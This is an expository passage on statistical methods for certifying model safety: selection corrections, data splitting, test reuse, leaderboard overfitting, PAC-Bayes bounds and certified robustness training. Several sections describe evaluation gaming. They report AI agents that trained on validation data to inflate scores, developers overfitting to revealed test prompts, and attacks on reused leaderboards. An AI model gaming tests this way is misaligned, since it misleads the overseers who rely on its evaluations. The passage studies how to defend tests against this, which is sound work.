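The size of the correction for selection depends heavily on the winning margin. Suppose higher scores mean safer models, the standard error is 1, and the winner scores 2.5. The ordinary 95% lower bound on its true value is 0.86. The conditional bound accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 0, the conditional bound is 0.73, so the correction is small. If the runner-up scored 2.4, the conditional bound is about −27, because a score that had to be above 2.4, and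 was only just above it, is almost no evidence of how low the true value might be.

Neufeld and colleagues note that such cases are common enough to make the average width of these intervals infinite. Andrews and colleagues offer a compromise for people who need only the ordinary guarantee. Their hybrid method starts with a simultaneous interval at a higher confidence level, then conditions on the winner's true value lying inside it. The resulting interval is never wider than the initial one. With 50 policies, its typical width was smaller than that of the plain simultaneous interval in every case they tried.

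Adding some randomness to the choice is another way to avoid very wide intervals. In a simulation with 200 observations, Neufeld and colleagues compared five ways of using a decision tree to find groups with different averages and then estimating each group's average. When the groups were of similar quality, adding noise to the search and conditioning on its result gave narrower intervals than splitting the data. But the statistician has to derive a new conditional distribution for each kind of search.

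### Data carving

After a split, the final test ignores the data used to search for a candidate. This is often wasteful, because knowing which candidate won reveals only part of the information in those data. Fithian and colleagues proposed an alternative called data carving, in which the search still uses one part of the data, but the test uses all of it, conditional on the search's choice. They proved that under general conditions some test of this kind does better than any based on splitting.

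How much carving gains over splitting depends on how much information the selection data still holds once we know which model was chosen. Suppose a search uses 75 prompts and accepts only a model that gives no harmful answers to them. All 75 of the chosen model's answers must then have been harmless, so they add no further information, and carving gives exactly the same test as splitting. If the search also accepted models with up to three harmful answers, the exact number would still be informative, and carving could use it.

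Carving also needs a mathematical description of the search. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) loosens this requirement by allowing the selection to be any function of the data and a random variable. That covers many more procedures, but the conditional distribution still depends on which other data sets would have led to the same choice. For a trained network, checking this directly would require retraining it on many alternative data sets.

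### Splitting one measurement in two

Some data can't be split into one set of observations for choosing and another for certifying. If each candidate has only one measurement, for example, a candidate chosen using half of the measurements has none in the other half to certify it with. *Data fission* (2021) describes how to split each measurement instead, by adding noise.

For a normal measurement Y with mean μ and known variance σ², choose a fraction ε between 0 and 1, draw noise Z with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and compute

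part for choosing = εY + Z

part for testing = (1 − ε)Y − Z

The two parts add up to Y. They contain Z with opposite signs, which exactly cancels the correlation from sharing Y. Since they are also jointly normal, they are independent. However the search uses the first part, an ordinary interval based on the second will still be valid. A larger ε gives the search more of the information and the test less.

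Neufeld and colleagues call this data thinning when the parts are independent and keep the name fission for when they aren't. Fission covers more kinds of data, but the test must then use the distribution of the second part given the first, which can be difficult to work with. In *Discussion of "Data fission"*, Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) objected that the original paper left readers unsure how to apply the method beyond normal and Poisson data, and they supplied methods for several other distributions.

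Thinning replaces the assumption of independent observations with the assumption of a known distribution. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) points out that, for normal data, the analyst needs to know the variance before splitting the data. If the analyst gets the variance wrong, the parts are correlated, and the part used for the search contains information about the part used for the test.

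Neufeld and colleagues found signs of this in real data. They took 1,000 blood cells of a single type, had an algorithm sort them into two groups, and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the groups. Because the cells were all of one type, there should have been almost no real differences. Using the same data for both steps gave far too many small p-values. Thinning gave fewer, but still too many, probably because the gene counts didn't follow the assumed distributions.

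Thinning is a poor match for the 299-prompt test because a single yes-or-no outcome can't be divided into two independent, informative parts. The total number of harmful answers can be divided, but this amounts to dividing the prompts at random, which is ordinary splitting. Scores on a continuous scale could be thinned, but both parts would still come from the same prompts, so a model that had memorized its answers to them would do well on both.

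### Which remedy suits training

Conditioning requires someone to state exactly which data would have led to the same choice. This is easy for one comparison of 20 scores. But a language model results from a very large number of small updates, and from developers who looked at results, changed the training data, restarted failed runs and dropped ideas that seemed unpromising. Nobody can write that process down as a condition on the data. Neufeld and colleagues say that full conditional inference is unlikely to suit a choice made through informal, unrecorded exploration.

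Simultaneous bounds hold however the search was run, but they require developers to specify every model it could have selected. Developers can do this when they are choosing among 20 finished models, but they can't list every network that training could have produced, except by counting all possible weights, which is too broad to be useful.

If the developer splits the data and searches without the safety portion, the independence proof shows that this portion works as well as newly collected data for testing the chosen candidate, however the search was done. The developer can therefore use an ordinary bound and decide beforehand how many prompts to reserve. Splitting also gives conditional coverage, so the guarantee holds even in runs where the search ends at a bad candidate.

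It requires more data, which is often tolerable when testing language models because a tester can usually get more prompts, whereas a medical researcher may not be able to find more patients.

The observations also have to be independent, and Fithian and colleagues note that measurements taken close together in time or space often aren't. Prompts written from shared templates have the same problem. If a tester randomly splits them into two sets, most templates will end up in both, and a model trained on one set will have seen prompts similar to those in the other. All the prompts from a template need to go in the same set.

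### Testing several finalists

A developer who splits the data can still test more than one candidate. The developer can use the candidate data to produce a short list, then choose among the finalists on the safety data, with a simultaneous bound to account for that choice. By then, the number of candidates is small and known.

Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, develop this idea for models that sort cases into two classes. They pick the best of several promising models on the evaluation data, then compute a lower bound on its performance that accounts for the selection. The standard advice is to pick one model before using the evaluation data. In their simulations, with 100 regression models to choose from and a few hundred observations in total, the bounds reliably reached their stated coverage. The bounds were about equal to or higher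 than those from standard methods, and the chosen models performed better, especially when data were scarce.

Rink and Brannath's correction is smaller than Bonferroni's when the models resemble one another. It resamples the evaluation data many times and each time records how far the luckiest model exceeds its usual score. When the models are nearly identical, the luckiest is hardly luckier than the rest, so the correction is small. The method fails when a model makes no mistakes, because every resample of a perfect record is also perfect. For that case, Rink and Brannath suggest the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which the 299-prompt test already uses.

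A rough calculation shows how much a short list could help. If five finalists split a δ of 5% equally, each must answer 459 prompts without a harmful answer, instead of 299. A single model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes the original test 74% of the time. If all five finalists have that harm rate and fail independently, at least one passes the stricter test 99% of the time. Some of the gain comes from the extra data, since a single model given 473 prompts and allowed one harmful answer would pass 92% of the time. Finalists from the same training run would also tend to fail together, which would reduce the advantage further.

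Sometimes the aim is to report on every model that passed, not just the best. Dzemski and colleagues construct conditional confidence intervals for all the effects that a multiple-testing procedure declares significant, assuming that the estimates are approximately normal. They applied the method to more than 370 mutual funds and found that some of the apparent winners still beat the market by a meaningful margin after the correction. In their simulations, Bonferroni intervals missed the true value too often for effects that had only just reached significance and were needlessly wide for those far beyond it. A model that barely passes a safety test is like an effect that barely reaches significance, so its reported harm rate is the most likely to be too low.

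The guarantee for a short list of candidates holds only if the developer fixes the whole list before seeing any result on the safety data. If one candidate fails and the developer uses that result to build a replacement, the replacement is not independent of the data that would be used to test it.

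## Trying again after a failed test

When a candidate model fails, the developer usually changes something and submits again. If the tester reuses the same prompts, the developer already knows that at least one of them drew a harmful answer from the previous model. A developer who keeps changing the model until it passes will end up with one that does well on those prompts, whether or not it does well on others. How much less reliable the test becomes depends on whether each attempt gets new prompts and on how much the developer learns from each result.

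### New data for every attempt

Thomas and colleagues built retrying into an incremental version of High Confidence Policy Improvement. They named it Daedalus, after the mythical father who urged Icarus to be careful. The algorithm keeps a list of policies that have passed, which at first holds only the existing policy. In each round it does the following:

1. It runs the listed policy with the best predicted performance and records a batch of new trajectories.
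2. It adds a fifth of them to the candidate data and the rest to the safety data.
3. It searches for a candidate and tests it.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than everything on the list, it joins the list, and the algorithm discards the safety data.

The chance of at least one false certificate in k rounds is at most min(1, kδ), the same limit as for several candidates tested at once. With δ at 5%, the limit is 50% after ten rounds. The 2015 paper gave the limit as min(1, 2δ), which would have been 10% however long the algorithm ran. Thomas (2017) corrected the formula in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* after a reader noticed the mistake. Thomas adds that kδ may be too pessimistic. If the ten rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, but they share candidate data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower limit still holds.

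To keep the total error at 5%, a developer can divide it equally among the planned attempts (the Bonferroni correction). If the number of attempts is unknown, each attempt can get a smaller share than the one before. For example, attempt i can get 6/(π²i²) of the total, because these shares never add up to more than 1. In the zero-harm test, the first attempt then needs 348 clean prompts and the twentieth needs 944.

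### Keeping the old safety data

A second version, Daedalus2, never discards its safety data, so the set grows with every round and the bound tightens. Thomas and colleagues recommend this version because they think reusing the data does little to bias later searches towards policies that will pass a test on the same data. They expected their distribution-free bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh the error from this reuse.

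But reusing the old safety data breaks the proof, because those data have already influenced the choice of the new candidate. The first verdict, which depends on them, determines which policy runs next and generates the next trajectories. The search uses some of those trajectories to choose the new candidate, which is then tested partly on the old safety data. The weighted returns may therefore no longer be unbiased estimates of the candidate's performance. With the distribution-free bound, the guarantee holds until the first change of policy, because until then the original policy generates all the data regardless of the verdicts.

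In Mountain Car, with 200 trajectories and the approximate bounds, the single-use algorithm reached an average performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86, which the paper attributes to collecting data with steadily better policies. The low error rates reported earlier for these experiments are for Daedalus2, so the bias didn't noticeably raise them, but those searches weren't designed to exploit the verdicts.

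### Pass or fail, and nothing else

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) shows that one hidden data set can work for many attempts if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed and stops at the first pass.

Suppose the developer submits candidate A. If A passes, the process ends. If A fails, the developer builds B from the candidate data and the knowledge that A failed, and if B fails, builds C. Every verdict along this path is "fail", so the safety data can affect only where the sequence stops, not which candidate comes next.

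In principle, the developer could have written out the whole list of candidates before the test by pretending that each one had failed. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that this is impractical when candidates are expensive to build, and the pass/fail rule makes it unnecessary. As with a list fixed in advance, k attempts give a false certificate with probability at most kδ.

(The same argument covers a quirk in Daedalus. Its text describes safety sets of constant size, but the printed pseudocode discards the data only after a policy joins the list, so data from failed rounds carry over. The kδ limit survives this.)

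For the zero-harm test with a total error of 5%, the argument gives these numbers:

| Attempts allowed | Hidden prompts, reused every time | Total if every attempt gets new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 20 | 597 | 11,940 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 986,000 |

The developer has to set the number of attempts beforehand, and the tester has to keep the prompts secret. A model with a harm rate of 1% gives about six harmful answers on 597 prompts. If the tester shows the developer the six prompts that produced them, the developer can train the model to refuse those prompts and pass on the second attempt, even though its harm rate on other prompts has barely changed.

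Stopping the search matters as much as keeping the test secret. Nakkiran and Błasiok also allow a search to continue until it has passed several times, as a developer might when certifying successive releases. With s attempts and r passes, their limit on the error is s^r × δ. Twenty attempts with two passes therefore require correcting for 400 candidates, which takes 895 clean prompts. The required number of prompts grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

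### What exact scores reveal

A developer who learns the number of harmful answers can lower it much more easily than one who learns only whether the model passed. Suppose the developer makes small random changes that leave the true harm rate at 1%. The count on the 597 prompts will still go up and down by luck. By keeping each change that lowers it, the developer can go from six harmful answers to five, then four, and eventually none. A developer who sees only pass or fail can't tell a model with five harmful answers from one with six, and so doesn't know which changes to keep.

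*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies how many averages an analyst can estimate from n records. The number can grow exponentially with n if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but only in proportion to n if each question may depend on earlier answers and those answers are exact averages from the data. Adding random noise to each answer raises the limit for such dependent questions to roughly n².

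A simulation in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, shows how large the error can be. Each record had 10,000 random features and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 held out, kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 1/√n in size, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both the training and held-out data, but only 50% on new data.

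The 63% figure is about what chance would produce. A random feature meets both conditions with probability 2 × 0.159², or 5%, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000. These have an average correlation of about 1.5/√n, or 0.015. Adding up 500 features multiplies this by √500, giving 0.34, and a normally distributed score with an apparent signal of 0.34 standard deviations is right 63% of the time. Nakkiran and Błasiok describe the same process in general terms, as combining many weak hypotheses into a strong one that is false.

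The analyst didn't need exact scores here. The held-out data gave only a yes or no for each feature, but there were 10,000 answers, and about 500 were yes. Yes-or-no answers protect a search that stops after one yes or a few, but this search continued through hundreds.

### Counting the bits

One rule based on description length covers all these cases. If everything the developer has learned from the safety data fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possibilities for what that information is. Each leads to one next candidate, so at most 2^k candidates could come up for testing. Dwork and colleagues conclude that the error is at most 2^k × δ.

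In the zero-harm test, each extra bit requires about 69 more clean prompts. Twenty pass-or-fail verdicts amount to 20 bits, and testing the next candidate at a total error of 5% takes 1,678 prompts. If the search stops at the first pass, far fewer histories are possible, which is why 20 attempts needed only 597 prompts.

Reporting exact counts requires many more prompts. A count of harmful answers on m prompts can take m + 1 values, so there are (m + 1)^20 possible sequences of 20 counts. Correcting for all of them requires about 20,000 prompts, more than the 11,940 needed to give every attempt a new set. This is a worst-case allowance, since most of those sequences are very unlikely, but under it a tester who reports exact counts may as well collect new data.

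### Thresholdout

Developers often need to know more than pass or fail, and the 2015 paper's Thresholdout algorithm rations that information. The developer can study the candidate data freely but reaches the safety data only through the algorithm. For each question, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout goes through these steps:

1. It calculates the answer on the candidate data and on the safety data.
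2. It checks whether the two differ by more than a threshold, to which it adds random noise.
3. If they don't, it reports the answer from the candidate data. The developer learns only that the safety data roughly agree.
4. If they do, it reports the answer from the safety data with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise gives the algorithm differential privacy, a property developed to protect personal records. Changing any single record barely changes the probability of any output, so the developer can't learn much about particular records and can't fit a model to them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the safety data, as long as the number of deductions grows more slowly than the square of that size.

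In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout used a threshold of 0.04 and kept the reported accuracy close to 50%. When the researchers gave 20 of the features a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Those settings were looser than the proof requires. Suppose a developer has a budget of one deduction and wants to ask 20 questions about a harm rate, with 95% confidence that every answer is correct to within half a percentage point. The published theorem requires about 450 million safety records for this. Dwork and colleagues say the theoretical values aren't meant for direct use, but a certificate that relies on the theorem has to use them.

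Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that this was a general problem. Even after they tightened the guarantees for noisy answers, splitting the data into one piece per question did better unless both the data set and the number of questions were large. Their own method, Guess and Check, lets the developer propose an answer and a margin of error by any means, including unproven ones. It then checks the guess against held-out data and, if the guess fails, returns a rounded answer instead. Each failed guess makes later checks stricter. Guess and Check beat splitting even with modest amounts of data, because it corrects for overfitting that has happened instead of the worst that could happen.

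### Limits on adaptive questions

In the worst case, even better ways of adding noise can't get far beyond n² questions. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen questions. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption.

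The proof describes an analyst who reconstructs the hidden data from the answers. The analyst uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated films and software back to the buyer. About n² questions built from such a code identify one hidden record. The analyst leaves that record out of the next set of questions, identifies another, and continues until almost the whole sample is known. The analyst can then easily ask a question for which the answer computed from the sample is badly wrong. Encryption prevents the answering method from computing how the questions apply to records outside its sample.

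*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduced the limit to about n², roughly the number that noisy answers can already handle. It uses a code that can identify all the hidden records in one continuous interaction. If each record has at least on the order of n² attributes, the limit applies even to a method with unlimited computing power.

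These theorems concern a method that must answer every question accurately, even for an analyst who knows the true distribution and is trying to cause an error. A tester who gives only pass-or-fail verdicts and stops at the first pass has a much easier task. But the theorems do rule out a public service that returns accurate scores indefinitely from one hidden data set and remains valid for any user.

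### Reused benchmarks in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused test sets for years with far less caution. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle, which runs data-analysis competitions, as clear evidence of the harm. Competitors see their scores on one test set while they work, but the final ranking uses another. The final scores often showed significant overfitting to the first set.

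Larger studies in 2019 were more reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by closely following the original procedures. Models were less accurate on the new images, but each percentage point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. If reuse of the old tests had caused the drop, later models should have lost more accuracy, since their developers had had longer to adapt to those tests. They lost less, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private leaderboard scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

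There are several explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer distinct candidates. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt suggested in 2015 that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best result so far and ignore the rest, which limits how much they learn from the test.

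In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a third explanation, that successful strategies have short descriptions. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. In one experiment, the agent learned only whether each model beat its previous best. It matched or slightly outperformed an agent that saw full scores on all eight tasks. In another, a second agent had to reproduce the first agent's result from the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its result was within 5% of the first agent's, or better, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

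The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. None of those 38 advantages remained after a 128-token summary. The test also raised a false alarm at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

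This evidence only partly applies to safety tests. The 2019 studies were mainly about whether better models still ranked higher, whereas a certificate depends on the absolute harm rate. Bertran and colleagues did calculate guarantees for absolute accuracy on five of their tasks, allowing for 50 submissions and up to seven improvements. The margins, 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, are narrow enough to show real progress in accuracy, but most of that range is too wide to certify a harm rate below 1%.

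### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards for language models often report several scores, which makes reusing the test data riskier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers users who weight the criteria differently, so many models can each be the best for some user. In the worst case, the data needed to track the best score grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, it is enough for the data to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When the number of criteria is itself proportional to that logarithm, the data must grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

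They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule that assigned each question to one of two existing models. The attacker used the feedback to decide which rules to keep, then combined those rules by majority vote into a final entry. In one version, the leaderboard showed a submission's overall score only when it set a record. In the other, it showed a submission's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one.

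With record scores only, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. With task scores, this rose to 95.2%. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But safety evaluations that report a separate harm rate for each category give feedback similar in detail to task scores.

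Correcting for repeated attempts also requires an honest count of them. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before its Llama 4 release. Choosing the best of them inflates its score through the winner's curse, and an outsider who sees only the published score can't correct for the other 26. Singh and colleagues recommend that every submitted model's score stay public and that each company test no more than, say, three versions at a time. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

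Companies also receive data from the prompts and votes their models attract. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that developers can overfit to the leaderboard, though it could reflect real improvement on the kinds of questions Arena users ask.

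Sometimes the test questions themselves leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only their initial training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Limiting feedback to pass or fail can't protect a test whose questions a model has already memorized.

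## Training directly on a bound that holds for every candidate

Most of the methods so far keep the safety data out of the search or limit how much information the search gets from them. A uniform bound holds for all candidates at once, so these restrictions are unnecessary. The search can use all the data, calculate the bound for any candidate, and look for the candidate with the lowest bound.

Write U(θ, D) for the upper bound that data D give on the harm rate g(θ) of candidate θ. An ordinary bound satisfies

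for each θ: Pr( g(θ) ≤ U(θ, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

while a uniform bound satisfies

Pr( for every θ: g(θ) ≤ U(θ, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ at 5%, an ordinary bound can be too low for any given candidate on 5% of data sets, and those data sets may differ between candidates. An optimizer that searches enough candidates for the lowest bound will therefore tend to find one whose bound is too low. With a uniform bound, the data sets on which the bound is too low for at least one candidate have a total probability of at most 5%. On all other data sets, the bound is correct for every candidate, including the one the optimizer picks.

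The simultaneous intervals for 20 finished models were uniform bounds that divided δ equally among the candidates. Equal division doesn't work for training, which chooses from far too many candidates.

A tester can instead split δ unequally before seeing the data, giving large shares to candidates the optimizer seems likely to choose and tiny shares to the rest. The optimizer can still choose any candidate, but an unexpected choice needs more evidence. In the zero-harm test, a candidate with half of δ needs 368 clean prompts and one with a millionth needs 1,673, however many other candidates there are.

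### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply this idea to neural networks. A network's weights vary continuously, so any exact setting would get a share of zero. The theory therefore uses probability distributions over settings. The developer fixes one distribution, the prior P, without using the data that will go into the certificate. Training then produces another, the posterior Q, and the system draws a fresh network from Q for each input. Training can choose Q in any way. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an unrestricted distribution, which doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule despite the name "posterior".

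With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent data points, the following holds for all Q simultaneously:

kl(empirical risk, true risk) ≤ ( KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n / δ) ) / n

The empirical risk is Q's average error rate on the data, and the true risk is its average error rate on new inputs from the same source. The function on the left, kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), measures the gap between two error rates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right, KL(Q, P), measures how far training has moved Q from the prior.

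Suppose a network makes no errors on 10,000 examples, the divergence is 500, and δ is 5%. The right-hand side is (500 + 8.3)/10,000, or 0.0508. With no errors, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − true risk), so the true risk is at most 1 − e^(−0.0508), or about 5%. If training had not moved from the prior, the divergence would be zero and the same data would give a bound of 0.08%. The bound would fall below 1% only if the divergence were no more than 92.

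When P and Q are normal distributions with the same spread, moving one weight by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence. A divergence of 500 therefore lets 1,000 weights move that far, which is few in a network with millions. Weights that can vary without affecting the answers needn't add to the divergence, because Q can leave them as spread out as they were in the prior.

The bound holds for every Q, so it also covers the program that memorises 299 test prompts and does harm on half of all others. Unless the data are among the unlucky 5%, that program's divergence from the prior must be at least 200, and its certificate can't be lower than 50%. The developer chose the prior before anyone drew the prompts, so the prior could hardly have favoured a program containing those exact prompts.

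### Minimising the certificate

Since the bound holds for every Q, training can minimise it by gradient descent, with two practical changes. The number of errors doesn't respond to tiny changes in the weights, so training uses a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The inequality above also doesn't give an explicit formula for the upper bound, which training usually needs.

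The formulas in use are all somewhat looser than the exact solution. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) compares several and adds two new ones. The table applies three of these formulas to the example above, where r is the empirical risk and K is the right-hand side of the inequality.

| Upper bound on the true risk | Value in the example |
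|---|---|
| r + √(K/2), the classic formula | 15.9% |
| (√(r + K/2) + √(K/2))², from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 10.2% |
| r + K + √(2rK), from García-Pérez and colleagues | 5.1% |
| exact solution | 5.0% |

A loose formula can't make the certificate false, because the developer calculates the final certificate from the exact solution after training. But it can lead the search to a poor choice of Q, such as one too close to the prior.

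This kind of training became a serious option for large networks after Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, revived an idea from 2001. Many existing bounds were vacuous for such networks, meaning too high to be informative. Dziugaite and Roy optimised a PAC-Bayes bound directly and got nonvacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples.

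Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified much lower error rates on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their best certificate was an error rate of at most 1.55%, for a network with a 1.04% error rate on separate test images. To get it, they trained the prior on half of the training images and calculated the certificate on the other half. With a random prior, the same kind of network had a certificate of 21.65% and a test error of 5.13%.

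Most of the improvement therefore came from splitting the data. In the better run, Q barely moved from the trained prior, and the prior's central network already had a test error of 1.04%. If that network had the same error rate on the 30,000 images in the second half, an ordinary bound would have given about 1.2%. García-Pérez and colleagues object to trained priors for this reason. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, they consider the approach equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, with extra complexity.

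They used random priors instead, which weakened their certificates. On MNIST, their best certified error rate for a plain fully connected network was 31.5%, the same as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for that design five years earlier. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, their best certified error rate was about 74%, for a network with only about 10,000 weights. The bounds were vacuous for the deeper networks people normally use on CIFAR-10.

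These figures are far from a 1% limit. In the 2020 experiments, the fully connected network with a random prior had a divergence of about 8,300 on 60,000 images. A 1% certificate would have required a divergence below about 590, even if the network had made no errors.

The theorem covers every posterior but only one prior, so the optimizer can't also search freely over priors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried many settings, including different priors, and kept the run with the best certificate, which strictly requires a correction. They calculate that the correction would be small, since even 42 million settings would raise the 1.55% certificate only to about 1.8%, and they tried far fewer.

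### Training against a verifier

A bound can also hold for every candidate because it is proved mathematically for each one, without sampling. Researchers use such bounds to show that image classifiers are robust to attackers, who can often cause a wrong answer by changing every pixel very slightly. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change up to some size ε would alter the classifier's answer on a given image. A successful proof is correct however the developer found the classifier, so training against the verifier can't produce a false proof.

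Checking this exactly is too slow for most networks, so verifiers often calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works as follows:

1. It replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. At each layer of weights, it calculates the highest possible output by using the top of the interval for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights. It finds the lowest output in the opposite way.
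3. At each ReLU, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, it does the same to both ends of the interval.
4. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

In certified training, the network learns from these worst-case scores instead of its ordinary ones.

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore connections between quantities. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. More precise verifiers track some of these connections, so they certify more images on an ordinary network.

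Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that more careful verifiers were, surprisingly, worse for training. They trained the same MNIST network with five methods, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tightness score in the table reflects how much each method could certify on one ordinarily trained network.

| Method | Tightness score | Images certified after training with it |
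|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

A perfect optimizer would not have this problem. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method is strictly tighter than another, the best network under the tighter method certifies at least as many images. This is because the tighter method, applied to the looser method's best network, certifies every image that the looser method did. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so gradient descent must have missed better networks during training with hBox.

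They offer two reasons. Some tight methods switch between formulas as the weights change, which makes the bound jump. In a tiny network with one adjustable weight, CROWN's lower bound on an output drops from 1 to 0 as the weight passes zero, and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect the coming drop. Other bounds are continuous but very sensitive to the weights. When the first layer's weights shift in a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear, while DeepZ's bounds can be ratios of polynomials whose degree reaches 60,000 in a network with three layers of 100 neurons. Gradient descent easily gets stuck when optimizing such a bound.

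Fixing one of these problems often made another worse, and none of the modified methods that Jovanović and colleagues tried beat plain intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that smoothing the training loss gets around the difficulty. But *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) says the best methods still rely on intervals.

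### The cost of being easy to verify

The leading methods no longer train on a valid bound alone. They mix the interval bound, which overstates the worst-case loss, with the loss under an actual attack, which understates it. The mixture isn't a valid bound, but this does no harm because a separate, much more thorough verifier checks the finished network. As with High Confidence Policy Improvement, the search can use a biased prediction of the test if the test itself is sound.

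Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use a mixture of this kind. They first train a "teacher" network on attacked images only. A "student" network with the same architecture then learns to match the teacher's answers under attack while also keeping its interval bounds tight. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, the results were:

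| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |

The teacher did better than the student on unaltered images and under attack, but the verifier was tried on only ten images and could not settle any of them within 1,000 seconds. With so small a sample, the share it could have certified might be as high as 26% (the exact 95% upper bound). Nobody knows how robust the teacher is, since a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. But a developer who needs a certificate has to choose the student and accept a loss of more than nine points in accuracy on unaltered images. With changes of up to 8/255, the loss was almost 20 points and the verifier certified only 36% of images.

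Certified training therefore steers the search towards networks whose worst case is easy to calculate, which are not necessarily the most robust or accurate. This makes training more conservative but adds no slack to the test. Training purely on intervals is even more conservative. Melis and colleagues list such a network at 67.5% accuracy, with 56% of images certified.

Kaulen and colleagues found little progress on the larger pixel changes. They tuned older and newer methods with equal care and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness. For changes of 8/255, the original interval method was still among the best for developers who put ordinary accuracy first.

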